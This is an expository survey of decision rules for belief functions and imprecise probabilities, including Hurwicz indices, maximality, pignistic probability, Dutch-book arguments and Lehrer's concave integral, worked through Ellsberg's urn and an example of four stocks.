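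In both of these theories, the masses come from probabilities on some underlying space. Denœux also describes a theorem by Chunlai Zhou and co-authors that derives a utility function and a unique belief function on the states from preferences between acts. Jaffray's formula again gives the value of each act. Denœux finds the theorem's axioms technical and hard to interpret, but considers it the closest result so far to a version of Savage's theorem for belief functions.

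### What sets the index

The main objection to all these theories is that the evidence does not determine α. An investor choosing between f1 and f4 has to know whether α is 0.6 or 0.7, and cannot find out by studying the three scenarios further.

According to Denœux, Thomas Strat proposed interpreting α as the person's subjective probability that the ambiguity will turn out unfavourably. But which scenario is unfavourable depends on the act. For the mass of 0.3 on all three scenarios, it is scenario 3 for f1 and scenario 1 for f4. If α is 0.7, the person would have to assign a probability of 0.7 to scenario 3 when evaluating f1 and to scenario 1 when evaluating f4. These probabilities cannot belong to a single distribution, so they are inconsistent unless the person thinks the purchase affects the economy.

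Ma and colleagues propose calculating the index α from the masses. They add up m(A) × log₂|A| over sets of consequences and divide by log₂ of the total number of consequences, so more imprecise evidence gives a higher index. For a bet on black, α is 2/3, which makes the bet worth 2/9, less than the bet on red. The rule reproduces Ellsberg's choices, but Denœux considers it weakly justified otherwise. Under total ignorance α is 1, so the act with 999 winning states is worth 0 again.

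Shafer's decision theory replaces utilities with weighted goals. Denœux explains that an act gains the weight of the goals that the evidence shows it will achieve and loses the weight of those it will preclude, averaged over the focal sets. Apart from a constant, the score is the sum of weight × (Bel + Pl) over the goals. If the goals are nested, and the utility of an outcome is the total weight of the goals it meets, this sum is the lower expectation plus the upper expectation. Shafer's rule then ranks acts as the Hurwicz rule does with α = 1/2. The value 1/2 comes from counting achieved and precluded goals equally, which is again a value judgment.

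The objection also applies to the worst-case rule, since the evidence doesn't set α to 1 either. The evidence also doesn't determine utilities, and few people reject expected utility for that reason. An investor using their own money can answer the indifference question that defines α. Choosing α is harder for someone deciding on behalf of many people, because their answers may differ and the evidence doesn't favor any one of them.

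### Rules that leave acts unranked

A person who won't commit to an index can rank two acts only when their order is the same at every index. *Interval bound dominance* applies this rule by ranking f at least as high as g when both the lower and the upper expectation of f are at least as high as those of g. The Hurwicz value is a weighted average of these two expectations, so f's value is then at least as high as g's at every index.

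In *Basic Utility Theory for Belief Functions*, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2020) derive this rule from axioms. For total ignorance, they assume that relabelling states or merging duplicate states makes no difference, and that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. They allow only the preferences that follow from these assumptions by transitivity. One act is then provably at least as good as another exactly when its worst consequence is at least as good as the other's worst and its best is at least as good as the other's best.

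To add probabilities, they use axioms like Anscombe and Aumann's, but require a complete ranking only for precise prospects. An imprecise prospect ranks between two precise ones exactly when every precise prospect compatible with it does. Stock f1, with expectations from 29.0 to 35.6, is therefore better than a sure 28 and worse than a sure 36, but unranked against a sure 30. The caution axiom of Gilboa and colleagues would decide that comparison in favour of the sure 30.

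Three other rules compare acts through the distributions in the core. The table shows which of Denœux's stocks survive under each rule.

| Rule | When f ranks at least as high as g | Stocks that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dominance | The lower expectation of f is at least the upper expectation of g | f1, f2, f3, f4 |
| Maximality | The expectation of f is at least that of g under every compatible distribution | f1, f2 |
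| E-admissibility | No pairwise ranking: an act survives if it is best under some compatible distribution | f1, f2 |
| Interval bound dominance | Both expectations of f are at least those of g | f2 |

*Strong dominance* rejects very few options. The highest lower expectation among the four stocks is 30.2 and the lowest upper expectation is 35.6, so the rule rejects none of them. It compares f under one distribution with g under a different one, which makes it too demanding if a single true distribution applies to both. It can still screen out hopeless options with less computation than maximality, since 100 acts require 200 expectations rather than 9,900.

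Peter Walley's *maximality* criterion compares two acts by the lower expectation of their difference. The gamble f2 − f4 pays 27, −6 and −23 in the three scenarios, and its lower expectation is 0.4, so f2 beats f4 under every compatible distribution. The lower expectation of f2 − f3 is 5.1, which eliminates f3 too. But the lower expectation of f2 − f1 is −1.2, and that of f1 − f2 is −25.2, so neither stock beats the other. In Walley's terms, a person holding either one would not pay to exchange it for the other.

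Maximality also makes sense to someone who reads Bel as strength of evidence. As Denœux puts it, f beats g if someone who chose f can expect to gain more than someone who chose g, even when the ambiguity is resolved in favour of g.

Under *E-admissibility*, a criterion from the philosopher Isaac Levi, a single distribution must justify an act against all its rivals. f1 meets this requirement because it ranks first under the distribution (0.6, 0, 0.4), followed by f2 and then the other two stocks. In general, checking an act requires solving a linear programming problem.

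Maximality and E-admissibility agree on the stocks, but not always. Suppose there are two states and no evidence, and the options are a bet that pays 1 in the first state, a bet that pays 1 in the second, and a sure 0.4. The sure amount beats the first bet if state 1 has a probability below 0.4, and it beats the second if state 2 does, so maximality allows it. But the two probabilities can't both be below 0.4, so no distribution makes the sure amount best, and E-admissibility rejects it. The worst-case rule would choose it. Whether a reasonable person may take the sure 0.4 depends on whether a choice must be best under some single distribution or whether a guaranteed payoff is reason enough.

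A theory by Denœux and Prakash Shenoy lies between a fixed index and no index. Jaffray values a set of consequences by finding an equivalent lottery between the worst and best consequences overall. Denœux and Shenoy let that lottery leave some mass undivided on "worst or best". If a set is equivalent to mass 0.3 on the best, 0.5 on the worst and 0.2 undivided, its utility is the interval [0.3, 0.5]. One act ranks at least as high as another when both ends of its interval are at least as high as the other's.

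For the set {worst, best}, this interval corresponds to an index between 0.5 and 0.7. If the same range applied to every set, f1 would be worth between 31.0 and 32.3 and f4 between 30.4 and 35.8, so they would be unranked. A person whose range started at 0.7 would prefer f1. The theory reduces to Jaffray's when the equivalents leave no mass undivided. Zhou and colleagues object that the theory's continuity assumption, which guarantees that such equivalents exist, is not intuitive.

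### When a choice is forced

Incomplete rules work best when the agent can wait. An investor left with f1 and f2 can look for evidence about scenario 3, the only one in which f1 pays more, or keep whichever stock they already own. If the investor must buy today, the rule gives no basis for choosing between the two. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "decisions eventually have to be made", and leave the connection with complete rankings to later work.

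One remedy is to apply a second rule to the options that remain. Choosing whichever of f1 and f2 has the highest lower expectation gives f2, the same result as using the worst-case rule from the start. In the example with the two bets, however, applying E-admissibility first changes the result. It removes the sure 0.4, the guarantee that a cautious person wanted. The worst-case rule then applies only to the two bets, which each have a lower expectation of 0.

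Picking freely among unranked acts has a different problem: it can lead to a sure loss. Under interval bound dominance, f1 is unranked against both a sure 31 and a sure 30. A person who holds the sure 31 may therefore exchange it for f1, and later exchange f1 for the sure 30, losing 1 for certain. The person can avoid the loss by remembering the earlier option and refusing the second exchange, but then the choice depends on past holdings as well as on the acts now available.

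## Turning a belief function into one probability

A single probability distribution gives every act one expected utility, so it settles even a forced choice between f1 and f2. Bayesians hold that belief itself should take this form, so a person facing Ellsberg's urn should assign some probability to black. The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets used belief functions to describe evidence and converted them into probabilities only when someone had to act.

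### The Bayesian case

One Bayesian argument starts from Savage's sure-thing principle, under which changing a consequence that two acts share must not reverse their ranking. For example, adding the same prize for yellow to a bet on red and a bet on black gives no reason to switch between them. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay the same, and if it is not, the person faces the original choice. Together with Savage's other axioms, the principle implies expected utility with a single probability distribution.

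This reasoning works colour by colour. A defender of caution replies that the person must choose before seeing the ball, and that the added prize gives one of the bets a known chance of winning, since black-or-yellow has probability 2/3. The two sides disagree about whether knowing the odds can itself matter to a rational person.

The other argument concerns prices. *Coherence in the aggregate* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2015) describes Bruno de Finetti's version, the Dutch book, as by far the best-known betting method for modelling uncertainty. It measures a person's belief in A by the price at which the person would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if A happens. Suppose somebody uses the belief values for the urn as prices, 1/3 for red and 0 each for black and yellow. An opponent can buy all three bets for a total of 1/3 and collect 1 whatever the colour, so the person loses 2/3 for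 certain. If the prices added up to more than 1, the opponent would sell the three bets instead. Only prices that add up to exactly 1 are safe, and the same reasoning applied to other events shows that the prices must form a probability distribution. The argument doesn't select a particular distribution, since prices of 1/3, 0 and 2/3 are as safe as three equal prices.

### Smets's two levels

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, accepts this conclusion for betting but not for belief. Smets separates a *credal level*, where a person holds beliefs, from a *pignistic level*, where the person acts on them (*pignus* is Latin for a bet). Suppose a witness you consider reliable with probability 0.7 testifies that a killer is male. A Bayesian who starts with even odds on the killer's sex adds half of the remaining 0.3 and gets 0.85. Smets puts the belief at 0.7,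 because the extra 0.15 would be justified only if a random process had picked the killer from a population that is half male. If you have to bet, Smets's method also gives 0.85. The two methods can give different betting probabilities when more evidence arrives, since Smets updates the belief function before converting it to a probability.

The conversion divides each focal set's mass equally among its states to give the *pignistic probability*. Smets justifies it with an example in which two friends will toss a fair coin to decide which of them visits you. You want to buy whichever drink your visitor will ask for, out of coke, wine and beer. You could convert the masses for each friend into probabilities and then average those, or you could average the masses first and then convert. Smets requires both methods to give the same probabilities, a condition called *linearity*.

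Suppose the first friend always drinks coke, and you know only that the second drinks wine or beer. Equal division gives wine and beer probability 1/2 each for the second friend, so averaging over the friends gives coke 1/2, wine 1/4 and beer 1/4. Averaging the masses first puts 1/2 on coke and 1/2 on the pair of wine and beer, and dividing the pair's mass equally gives the same probabilities. Denœux also mentions the plausibility transformation, which makes each state's probability proportional to its plausibility. It gives each drink 1/3 when applied to the averaged masses, even though the coin alone gives coke a probability of 1/2.

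Linearity alone doesn't imply equal division, since a rule that gave each set's mass to its alphabetically first member would also be linear. Smets therefore adds the axioms that relabelling the states does not affect their probabilities and that impossible states get probability 0. As in Jaffray's theorem, linearity reduces the problem to mass functions with all their mass on a single set A. Swapping the labels of two states in A leaves the evidence unchanged, so all the states in A must be equally probable. States outside A are impossible and get probability 0, so each state in A gets 1/|A|. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets 2013, the online text of a 1990 paper) derives the same rule for any measure of belief that never falls as sets grow. It calls the rule a generalised principle of insufficient reason, after the principle of treating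 cases as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them.

Smets (2005) argued that linearity is unavoidable for anyone who accepts expected utility theory. Denœux and Shenoy, in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019), find that argument technical and "not very compelling". The worst-case rule also satisfies linearity, because an act's lower expectation under an average of mass functions is the average of its lower expectations under each one. Smets excludes that rule by demanding a single probability, and he bases that demand on the sure-loss argument.

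### The four stocks again

The pignistic probabilities of the three scenarios are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same as the Steiner point in the rule of Gajdos and colleagues.

| Stock | Lower expectation | Rank | Pignistic value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 29.0 | 2 | 31.8 | 3 |
| f2 | 30.2 | 1 | 43.8 | 1 |
| f3 | 2.8 | 4 | 21.8 | 4 |
| f4 | 22.3 | 3 | 33.4 | 2 |

Stocks f1 and f4 swap places in the ranking. The payoff of 76 from f4 in scenario 2 does not count toward its lower expectation, just as f3's 96 did not. The pignistic probability of that scenario is 0.2, so the payoff adds 15.2 to the value of f4.

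The rule has no parameter for caution. In the urn example, it gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so bets on red and black are equally good, and the rule cannot represent a preference for known odds. Denœux and Shenoy consider this a drawback. A Bayesian would reply that a rational person has no such preference.

### The choice of frame

A more serious difficulty is that the probabilities depend on how finely we describe the states. Suppose the yellow balls come in light and dark yellow, in unknown proportions. The mass of 2/3 now belongs to a set of three states, so black gets 2/9 instead of 1/3, and a bet on red becomes better than a bet on black. If we distinguish two shades of black instead, black gets 4/9 and the bet on black becomes better, even though we have learned nothing about how many balls are black. The lower expectation of the bet on black stays at 0 in both cases, because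 splitting a state doesn't change the worst payoff in a focal set.

Denœux illustrates the problem with an investor who has no evidence about the three scenarios. With equal probabilities, f4 is worth 41.0 and f2 is worth 40.3. Splitting scenario 1 according to whether there is life on Mars gives four states. If these are treated as equally likely, f2 rises to 42.5 and f4 falls to 36.25. An investor who then learned that Mars is lifeless would return to three states and switch from f2 to f4.

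Smets replies that the decision-maker must first fix a *betting frame*, the set of cases on which a person could place separate stakes, and only then convert the belief function. If every available bet treats light and dark yellow alike, they count as one element, and black keeps its probability of 1/3. This resolves the Mars example, since no stock pays differently depending on Martian life. But it also means that a bookmaker who starts taking separate bets on light and dark yellow lowers the value of a bet on black, even if no one has learned anything new about the urn.

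Smets accepts this kind of dependence, and illustrates it with a guard at a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. The guard reads in the manual that the first alarm means circuit C is in one of two states, and the second means circuit D is in one of three. The guard's pignistic probabilities are therefore 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. The guard then reads on the next page that C1 occurs exactly when D1 does. A Bayesian would have to revise at least one of the two probabilities, with no basis for deciding which. Smets lets the guard keep both, because the belief in each state is still 0 and the probabilities were computed on different frames. But a guard who bought a bet on C1 for 1/2 while selling a bet on D1 for 1/3 would lose 1/6 for certain, so all bets open at the same time need a common frame.

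The elements of the frame can be probability distributions instead of states. In *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013), the online text of a 1994 paper, Smets considers someone who knows only that the true distribution lies in a certain set. Using distributions as the elements amounts to treating all those in the set as equally likely and averaging them. For the stocks, averaging over the core gives probabilities of about 0.586, 0.186 and 0.229, and the value of f2 drops from 43.8 to 42.2.

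Dividing mass among consequences creates a different problem, because it can give an act a lower value than another act that is never better and sometimes worse. In an example from Denœux and Shenoy, there is no evidence about which of four states is true. One act pays $0, $1, $1,000 and $1,000 in those states, and another pays $0, $0, $999 and $1,000. Each act has three distinct prizes, and averaging those gives about $334 for the first act and $666 for the second, although the first is at least as good in every state. Jaffray's dominance axiom rules out this result. Dividing mass among the states avoids it and gives values of $500.25 and $499.75. But acts with the same masses on consequences can then have different values. An act that pays $0, $1, $1 and $1,000 has the same possible prizes as the first act, but is worth only $250.50.

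Wilson (1993), in *Decision-making with belief functions and pignistic probabilities*, regards the choice of frame as largely arbitrary and so considers every refinement of the frame. Across these refinements, the pignistic value of an act ranges between its lower and upper expectations. If the states with worse payoffs are split into many more pieces than those with better ones, nearly all of each focal set's mass goes to its worst state. For f1, splitting scenario 3 into 10,000 pieces and scenario 2 into 100, while leaving scenario 1 whole, lowers the pignistic value from 31.8 to 29.03, just above the lower expectation of 29.0. Splitting the better states instead moves it towards the upper expectation of 35.6. Someone with no reason to prefer one frame therefore still has the whole interval and has to choose among the rules for intervals.

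Some applications do supply a frame, such as a machine-learning classifier's fixed list of labels. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) trains neural networks to predict belief functions over sets of classes, so that a network can put mass on "cat or dog" when an image could show either. The pignistic probabilities determine the predicted class, and the width of the credal set measures how imprecise the prediction is. Ten classes have 1,013 subsets with two or more members, so the networks use only a selection, 20 of them in one series of tests. Manchingal also adapts the method to language models, which predict a belief function for each token (a short piece of text) and convert it into a distribution from which to choose the token. The choice of labels still affects the result. A mass of 0.6 on "cat or dog" gives cat a probability of 0.3, but only 0.2 if the list splits dogs into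 two kinds.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

The sure-loss argument assumes that a person has one price for each bet and lets the opponent decide who buys. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2018) drops this assumption. It defines the degree of belief in A as the highest price a person would pay for a bet on A. The lowest price they would sell it for can be higher. For someone who uses lower expectations, these two prices are Bel(A) and Pl(A). They are 0 and 2/3 for black, and both are 1/3 for red.

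An opponent can't exploit these prices. An opponent who buys bets on all three colours from this person pays 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 5/3 and gets back 1, and one who sells all three to the person receives 1/3 and pays out 1. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that nobody who satisfies Walley's conditions for a buyer can suffer a sure loss. They also show that if A and B cannot both happen, the buying price of a bet on "A or B" is at least the sum of the separate buying prices, and its selling price is at most the sum of the separate selling prices. When the buying and selling prices are equal, both must add exactly, and the prices form a probability distribution.

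So if people may decline to trade, the risk of sure loss is no reason to abandon belief functions. Someone who has to name a single price for each bet does need a distribution, but the argument gives no more reason to choose the pignistic one than any other. Having two prices can also make a cautious buyer miss a good deal. A buyer who considers offers one at a time will refuse a bet on black for 0.1 and then a bet on yellow for 0.1, although together they cost 0.2 and win with probability 2/3. The buyer can avoid this by considering the two offers together.

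The lower expectations over any credal set are safe buying prices, so safe prices need not come from a belief function. Kerkvliet and Meester therefore add a condition called *B-consistency*. If a person knows only that the truth lies in a set S, a bet guarantees its lowest payoff in S. The condition compares two collections of bets by adding up the guarantees of the individual bets in each. If the first collection's total is at least as high as the second's for every possible S, its buying prices must also add up to at least as much. A buyer who meets Walley's conditions is B-consistent exactly when the buyer's prices are the lower expectations for some mass function.

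Counting each bet's guarantee separately allows the prices of a bet on A and a bet on "not A" to add up to less than 1. When S leaves A open, each bet guarantees 0, so both prices can be 0. The two bets together always guarantee 1, so a condition that compared combined guarantees would make their prices add up to 1. Kerkvliet and Meester show that such a condition leads to ordinary probability.

Kerkvliet and Meester consider B-consistency very reasonable but grant that any requirement beyond avoiding sure loss is debatable. The earlier doubt about inclusion–exclusion applies here too. For the urn in which no colour makes up more than half of the balls, the cautious buying prices avoid sure loss but violate B-consistency.

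## Partial knowledge that no belief function captures

The decision rules compared so far start from a belief function, but knowledge about a distribution doesn't always take that form. In the urn where no colour makes up more than half of the balls, the lowest event probabilities are convex but don't form a belief function, yet the Choquet sum still gives the correct lower expectation. With other kinds of knowledge the Choquet sum is too low, and some knowledge isn't about the probabilities of events.

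### Two figures for four states

In the earlier example, the investor's firm sells in Asia and Europe. Sales are high in both regions in state 1, only in Asia in state 2, only in Europe in state 3, and in neither in state 4. Suppose the investor now knows that high sales have probability 1/2 in Asia and 1/2 in Europe, so P(1 or 2) = P(1 or 3) = 1/2, but has no information about whether sales in the two regions tend to rise and fall together.

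If state 1 has probability t, the two figures fix the distribution as (t, 1/2 − t, 1/2 − t, t), where t can be anything from 0 to 1/2. At t = 0, exactly one region does well, and at t = 1/2, both do well or neither does.

A contract pays 1 for each region with high sales, so it is the gamble (2, 1, 1, 0). Its expected value is 2t + (1/2 − t) + (1/2 − t) = 1, whatever t is. The Choquet integral uses only the lowest probability of each event:

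| Event | Lowest probability |
|---|---|
| Any single state | 0 |
| 1 or 2, 3 or 4, 1 or 3, 2 or 4 | 1/2 |
| 1 or 4, 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Any three states | 1/2 |

The contract pays more than 0 in states 1, 2 and 3, and more than 1 only in state 1. Its Choquet value is therefore 0 + 1(1/2) + 1(0) = 1/2, although the investor knows that its expected value is exactly 1. The probability that at least one region does well is lowest at t = 1/2, and the probability that both do is lowest at t = 0. The Choquet sum uses both minimums, but no single distribution gives both.

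The lower probabilities violate convexity on the example's first two events, "1 or 2" and "1 or 3". Each event has lower probability 1/2, for a total of 1, but their union has lower probability 1/2 and their intersection has 0, for a total of 1/2. Every belief function is convex, so no belief function has these lower probabilities. The masses would have to be 1/2 on each of the four pairs with known probability, −1/2 on each set of three states, and 1 on the whole space.

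Either figure alone would give a belief function, because each describes a single partition, but the two together do not, because their partitions cut across each other. Multiplying the figures would give each state probability 1/4, but this assumes that sales in the two regions are independent.

The value of 1/2 can be defended with the axioms in Zhang (2002), *Subjective ambiguity, expected utility and Choquet expected utility*. These are axioms for the Choquet integral of an *inner measure*, which assigns each event the highest known probability of any event inside it. In this example the inner measure equals the lowest probabilities in the table. Under Zhang's main axiom, the decision-maker approximates ambiguous acts by unambiguous ones. This sounds reasonable, but here the Choquet integral approximates each layer of the contract separately and so does not account for the contract being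 a sum of two bets with known odds.

### The nearest belief function

One response is to accept a slightly vaguer description that is convex. Montes, Miranda and Vicig, in *2-Monotone Outer Approximations of Coherent Lower Probabilities*, look for a convex capacity that loses as little information as possible and adds none. Such a capacity may reduce the lower bound on an event's probability but never raise it. They measure the loss as the sum of these reductions over all events. Using the four-state example with the states relabelled, they show that the smallest possible loss is 1 and that several capacities achieve it.

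One of these gives each of the four known pairs 1/4 instead of 1/2. It is a belief function with mass 1/4 on each pair, and it allows the probability of high Asian sales to be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. Ignoring the European figure also loses exactly 1, so the investor can't use this measure of loss to choose between making both figures less precise and discarding one.

Both choices undervalue the contract, whose expected value is exactly 1. The Choquet sum never rises when event values fall, so every approximation of this kind gives the contract a value of 1/2 or less. An investor who used one would prefer a sure 0.6 to the contract.

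The best approximation also becomes hard to compute as the number of states grows. The linear programme that Montes and colleagues use has 44 constraints for four states and about 51 million for twenty. A simpler method, described in the software documentation *Lower Probabilities*, removes each negative mass and reduces the positive masses on smaller sets to compensate. In the urn where no colour makes up more than half the balls, removing the −1/2 and treating the colours alike leaves 1/3 on each pair. The resulting belief function allows a colour to make up two thirds.

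### Knowledge that is not about events

In the four-state example, the lowest event probabilities still determine the credal set. Their core contains exactly the distributions that fit both figures, and minimising the contract's expectation over it gives the correct value of 1. The Choquet formula does not give this value, even though it uses the same probabilities.

The three-state example from Halpern and Pucella shows a greater loss. Its three distributions assign the probabilities 0, 3/8 and 5/8 to the states in rotation, and the gamble (1, 2, 3) has a lower expectation of 13/8. Adding a fourth distribution reduces the lower expectation to 11/8 without changing the lowest probability of any event. Two people can therefore agree on the lower probability of every event but differ by 1/4 on the lower expectation of a gamble.

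Halpern and Pucella say it should not be surprising that these lower probabilities are not a belief function. But even when the lower probabilities are a belief function, it can give the wrong lower expectation. Replacing 3/8 with 1/3 and 5/8 with 2/3 in the first three distributions makes the lowest probabilities 0 for single states and 1/3 for pairs. These are the values of the belief function with mass 1/3 on each pair. The lower expectation of (1, 2, 3) is 5/3, but the belief function gives 4/3. A belief function gives the right expectations only if the credal set is its whole core.

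Even a simple comparison of probabilities can be impossible for a belief function to capture. Suppose we know only that an urn of red, black and yellow balls has at least as many black balls as yellow. At most half the balls can then be yellow, so "red or black" has lower probability 1/2, and every other event except the certain one has lower probability 0. These lower probabilities form a belief function with mass 1/2 on "red or black" and 1/2 on all three colours. But its core includes an urn that is half red and half yellow, which we know is impossible. A gamble that pays 1 on black and loses 1 on yellow has a lower expectation of 0 given what we know, but −1/2 under the belief function.

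Halpern and Pucella also compare two formal languages, one for statements about the likelihood of events and one for the expectations of gambles. They prove that the likelihood language can express everything the expectation language can for single probability distributions and for belief functions, although their translation may be exponentially longer for belief functions. For sets of distributions, they prove that the expectation language can express more.

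### Lehrer's concave integral

Lehrer's *A new integral for capacities* (2007) replaces the Choquet integral with the *concave integral*, which gives the contract's correct value. A gamble with no negative payoffs can be written as a sum of bets on events, with non-negative stakes. Each such decomposition has a total, found by multiplying each stake by the capacity of its event and adding the results. The concave integral is the highest total that any decomposition gives.

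The contract is a bet of 1 on high Asian sales plus a bet of 1 on high European sales, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Every compatible distribution gives each event at least its lower probability, so no decomposition can total more than the contract's expected value under that distribution, which is 1.

The Choquet sum uses one particular decomposition, into bets on nested events, so it is never higher than the concave integral. Lehrer uses earlier work by László Lovász to show that the two are equal for every gamble exactly when the capacity is convex. Every belief function is convex, so Lehrer's integral gives the same expectations as Choquet's for belief functions.

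The two integrals also treat hedging differently. A bet on state 1 and a bet on "1, 2 or 3" are comonotonic, so the Choquet integral adds their values, 0 and 1/2. But together the bets form the contract, whose value is 1 whatever t is, although each bet's value depends on t, so they hedge each other against ignorance of t. Lehrer and Teper (2015), in *Subjective independence and concave expected utility*, accordingly use a person's preferences to identify which acts hedge each other. Their condition gives the concave integral a foundation in preferences.

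Lehrer also characterises the integral by its formal properties:

- For an additive capacity, it is the ordinary expected value.
- Multiplying all payoffs by a non-negative number multiplies the value by that number.
- *Concavity*: a mixture of two gambles is worth at least the same mixture of their values.
- If an additive measure P gives every event at least as much as v does, every gamble is worth at least as much under P as under v.
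- A bet on an event is worth at least the event's capacity.

The first property comes from the working paper *A New Integral for Capacities* (Lehrer 2005). The published article requires it only when there is a single state, and the stronger form makes the proof short. The second, third and fifth properties make a gamble worth at least the total of any decomposition. The first and fourth make it worth at most its expected value under any additive measure that is never below v. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the highest of those totals equals the lowest of those expected values, so only one value is possible. The Choquet integral is concave only for convex capacities, but it always has the other properties.

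One gamble *stochastically dominates* another if, for every payoff level, the capacity of reaching that level is at least as high. The Choquet integral never ranks a dominating gamble lower, but the concave integral, in exchange for concavity, sometimes does. The lower ranking seems right in the four-state example. A bet on high Asian sales dominates the contract in this sense, since both have capacity 1/2 of paying at least 1 and capacity 0 of paying 2. But the contract pays at least as much as the bet in every state and more in states 1 and 3.

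The concave integral can value a sure payoff of 1 at more than 1. Suppose there are three states, and let v(1 or 2) = v(1 or 3) = 3/4 and v(2 or 3) = 1, with 0 for single states and 1 for the whole space. A sure payoff of 1 is the sum of half-unit bets on the three pairs, so the concave integral values it at 3/8 + 3/8 + 1/2 = 5/4. The core of v is empty, so v can't describe partial knowledge of a real distribution. The concave integral is the minimum over the core exactly when the core is *large*, meaning that every additive measure that is at least v on every event is also at least some member of the core on every event. Lehrer states that lower probabilities calculated from known expectations have a large core, although they are typically not convex.

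### Partially specified probabilities

In Lehrer's theory of partially specified probabilities, the decision-maker can learn the expected values of some gambles under the true distribution, as well as the probabilities of events. Suppose that the number of black balls in Ellsberg's urn doubles overnight. The next day, only the impossible and certain events have known probabilities. But a gamble that pays 1 on red and 1/6 on black has a known expected value. If the urn began with g black balls, that value is (30 + g/3)/(90 + g), which is 1/3 for every g.

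The lowest event probabilities here form a belief function, with mass 1/5 on red, 2/15 on "red or black" and 2/3 on "black or yellow". Under this belief function, the gamble is worth 2/9. The concave integral for events also gives 2/9, because the belief function is convex. Lehrer therefore allows gambles with known expectations as pieces of a decomposition. This gamble is then a single piece, worth its known expectation of 1/3.

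Because these expectations are exact, the decision-maker can subtract pieces as well as add them. For example, 6/5 of the known gamble minus a sure 1/5 pays 1 on red, 0 on black and −1/5 on yellow, so it never pays more than a bet on red. Its expected value is (6/5)(1/3) − 1/5 = 1/5, which is the lowest possible probability of red. In general, the highest expected value of any combination of these pieces that never pays more than a given gamble equals that gamble's lowest expectation over all distributions that fit the known figures.

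De Marco and Romaniello (2015), in *On Games and Equilibria with Coherent Lower Expectations*, extend the idea from known expectations to known lower expectations. They study players who have only partial information about their opponents' strategies. Lower expectations can express comparisons such as "at least as probable as", which exact expectations can't always express. In another example, a player knows only the minimum probability with which an opponent uses each strategy. A belief function represents this knowledge exactly if each strategy gets its minimum probability as mass and the whole set of strategies gets the rest. Exact expectations generally can't represent it. Belief functions and partially specified probabilities therefore each cover cases that the other misses, and general credal sets cover both.

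### Choosing a representation

| What the decision-maker knows | Does a convex capacity fit exactly? | Does a belief function fit exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of the cells of one partition | Yes | Yes |
| A distribution trusted with weight 1 − e | Yes | Yes |
| A minimum probability for each state | Yes | Yes |
| A minimum and a maximum for each state | Yes | Not always |
| The probabilities of the cells of two crossing partitions | Not always | Not always |
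| A comparison between events, or a gamble's expected value | Not always | Not always |

The problem does not arise with only two states, because a credal set is then an interval for one probability, and a belief function can represent any such interval.

Belief functions can represent fewer kinds of partial knowledge than general credal sets, but they are easier to use. By the characterisation theorem, the event values determine every expectation, and each expectation is a simple sum. A person can also state and check such beliefs one event at a time. A general credal set requires a minimisation for every gamble, and Montes and colleagues point out that it has no simple general description in terms of its extreme points.

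This advantage is smaller when the knowledge consists of a few facts. The investor's two figures and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 give three equations in four unknowns, and a linear programme with those equations can value any contract. Lehrer shows that a finite list of gambles and their lowest values is enough to specify any credal set with finitely many corners. Halpern and Pucella find that checking whether a set of statements about expectations is consistent is NP-complete for credal sets, as it is for belief functions and single probabilities.

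A belief function is therefore well suited to evidence that has one of the forms in the first three rows of the table. For crossing figures or comparisons, it is better to keep the credal set, as some bandit algorithms do when they learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. Replacing the credal set with a vaguer belief function never overstates a lower expectation, but it can lead a person to give up some gain out of caution about something they already know.

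## Updating on evidence and changing one's plan

An agent with a single probability distribution can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which sets the new probability of A, given that B is true, to P(A and B)/P(B). Plans that were best before the news are then still best after it. This property is called *dynamic consistency*, and worst-case agents often lack it. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, state it as a test. If a person picks an act from those available before learning whether B is true, and B turns out to be true, that act should still rank at least as high as every available act that has the same consequences when B is false.

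### Two ways to take in "not yellow"

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and reports only that it is not yellow. One way to update is to apply Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the core, which is natural if we read Bel as a lower bound on probability. If black has probability λ before the report, red has probability (1/3)/(1/3 + λ) after it. This is 1/3 if the urn has no yellow balls and 1 if it has no black ones. The new lower probabilities are therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for black.

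Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, the online text of a 1990 conference paper, give a formula for these lower probabilities whenever Bel(B) is above 0:

Bel(A given B) = Bel(A and B) / [Bel(A and B) + Pl(B and not A)].

The formula works because a single way of allocating the masses both minimizes the probability of "A and B" and maximizes the probability of "B but not A". Fagin and Halpern also prove that the result is still a belief function, even though the lowest probabilities over a set of distributions often don't form one.

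The new belief function can still lose information. Suppose an urn holds 30 white balls, 30 green ones, and 30 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Once the agent learns that a drawn ball is not yellow, white and green are still equally likely, so a gamble that pays 1 on white and loses 1 on green has an expected value of exactly 0. The updated belief function has mass 1/3 on white, 1/3 on green, and 1/6 each on "white or blue" and "green or blue". The gamble's expected value under this function is −1/6. An agent that updates this way should therefore keep the updated distributions, not just the belief function.

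*Dempster's rule* moves the mass of each focal set to the part of the set that the evidence leaves possible, drops the focal sets that the evidence excludes, and rescales the remaining masses to total 1. In Ellsberg's urn, learning that the ball is not yellow leaves 1/3 on red and moves the 2/3 on "black or yellow" to black, so red and black now have unambiguous probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

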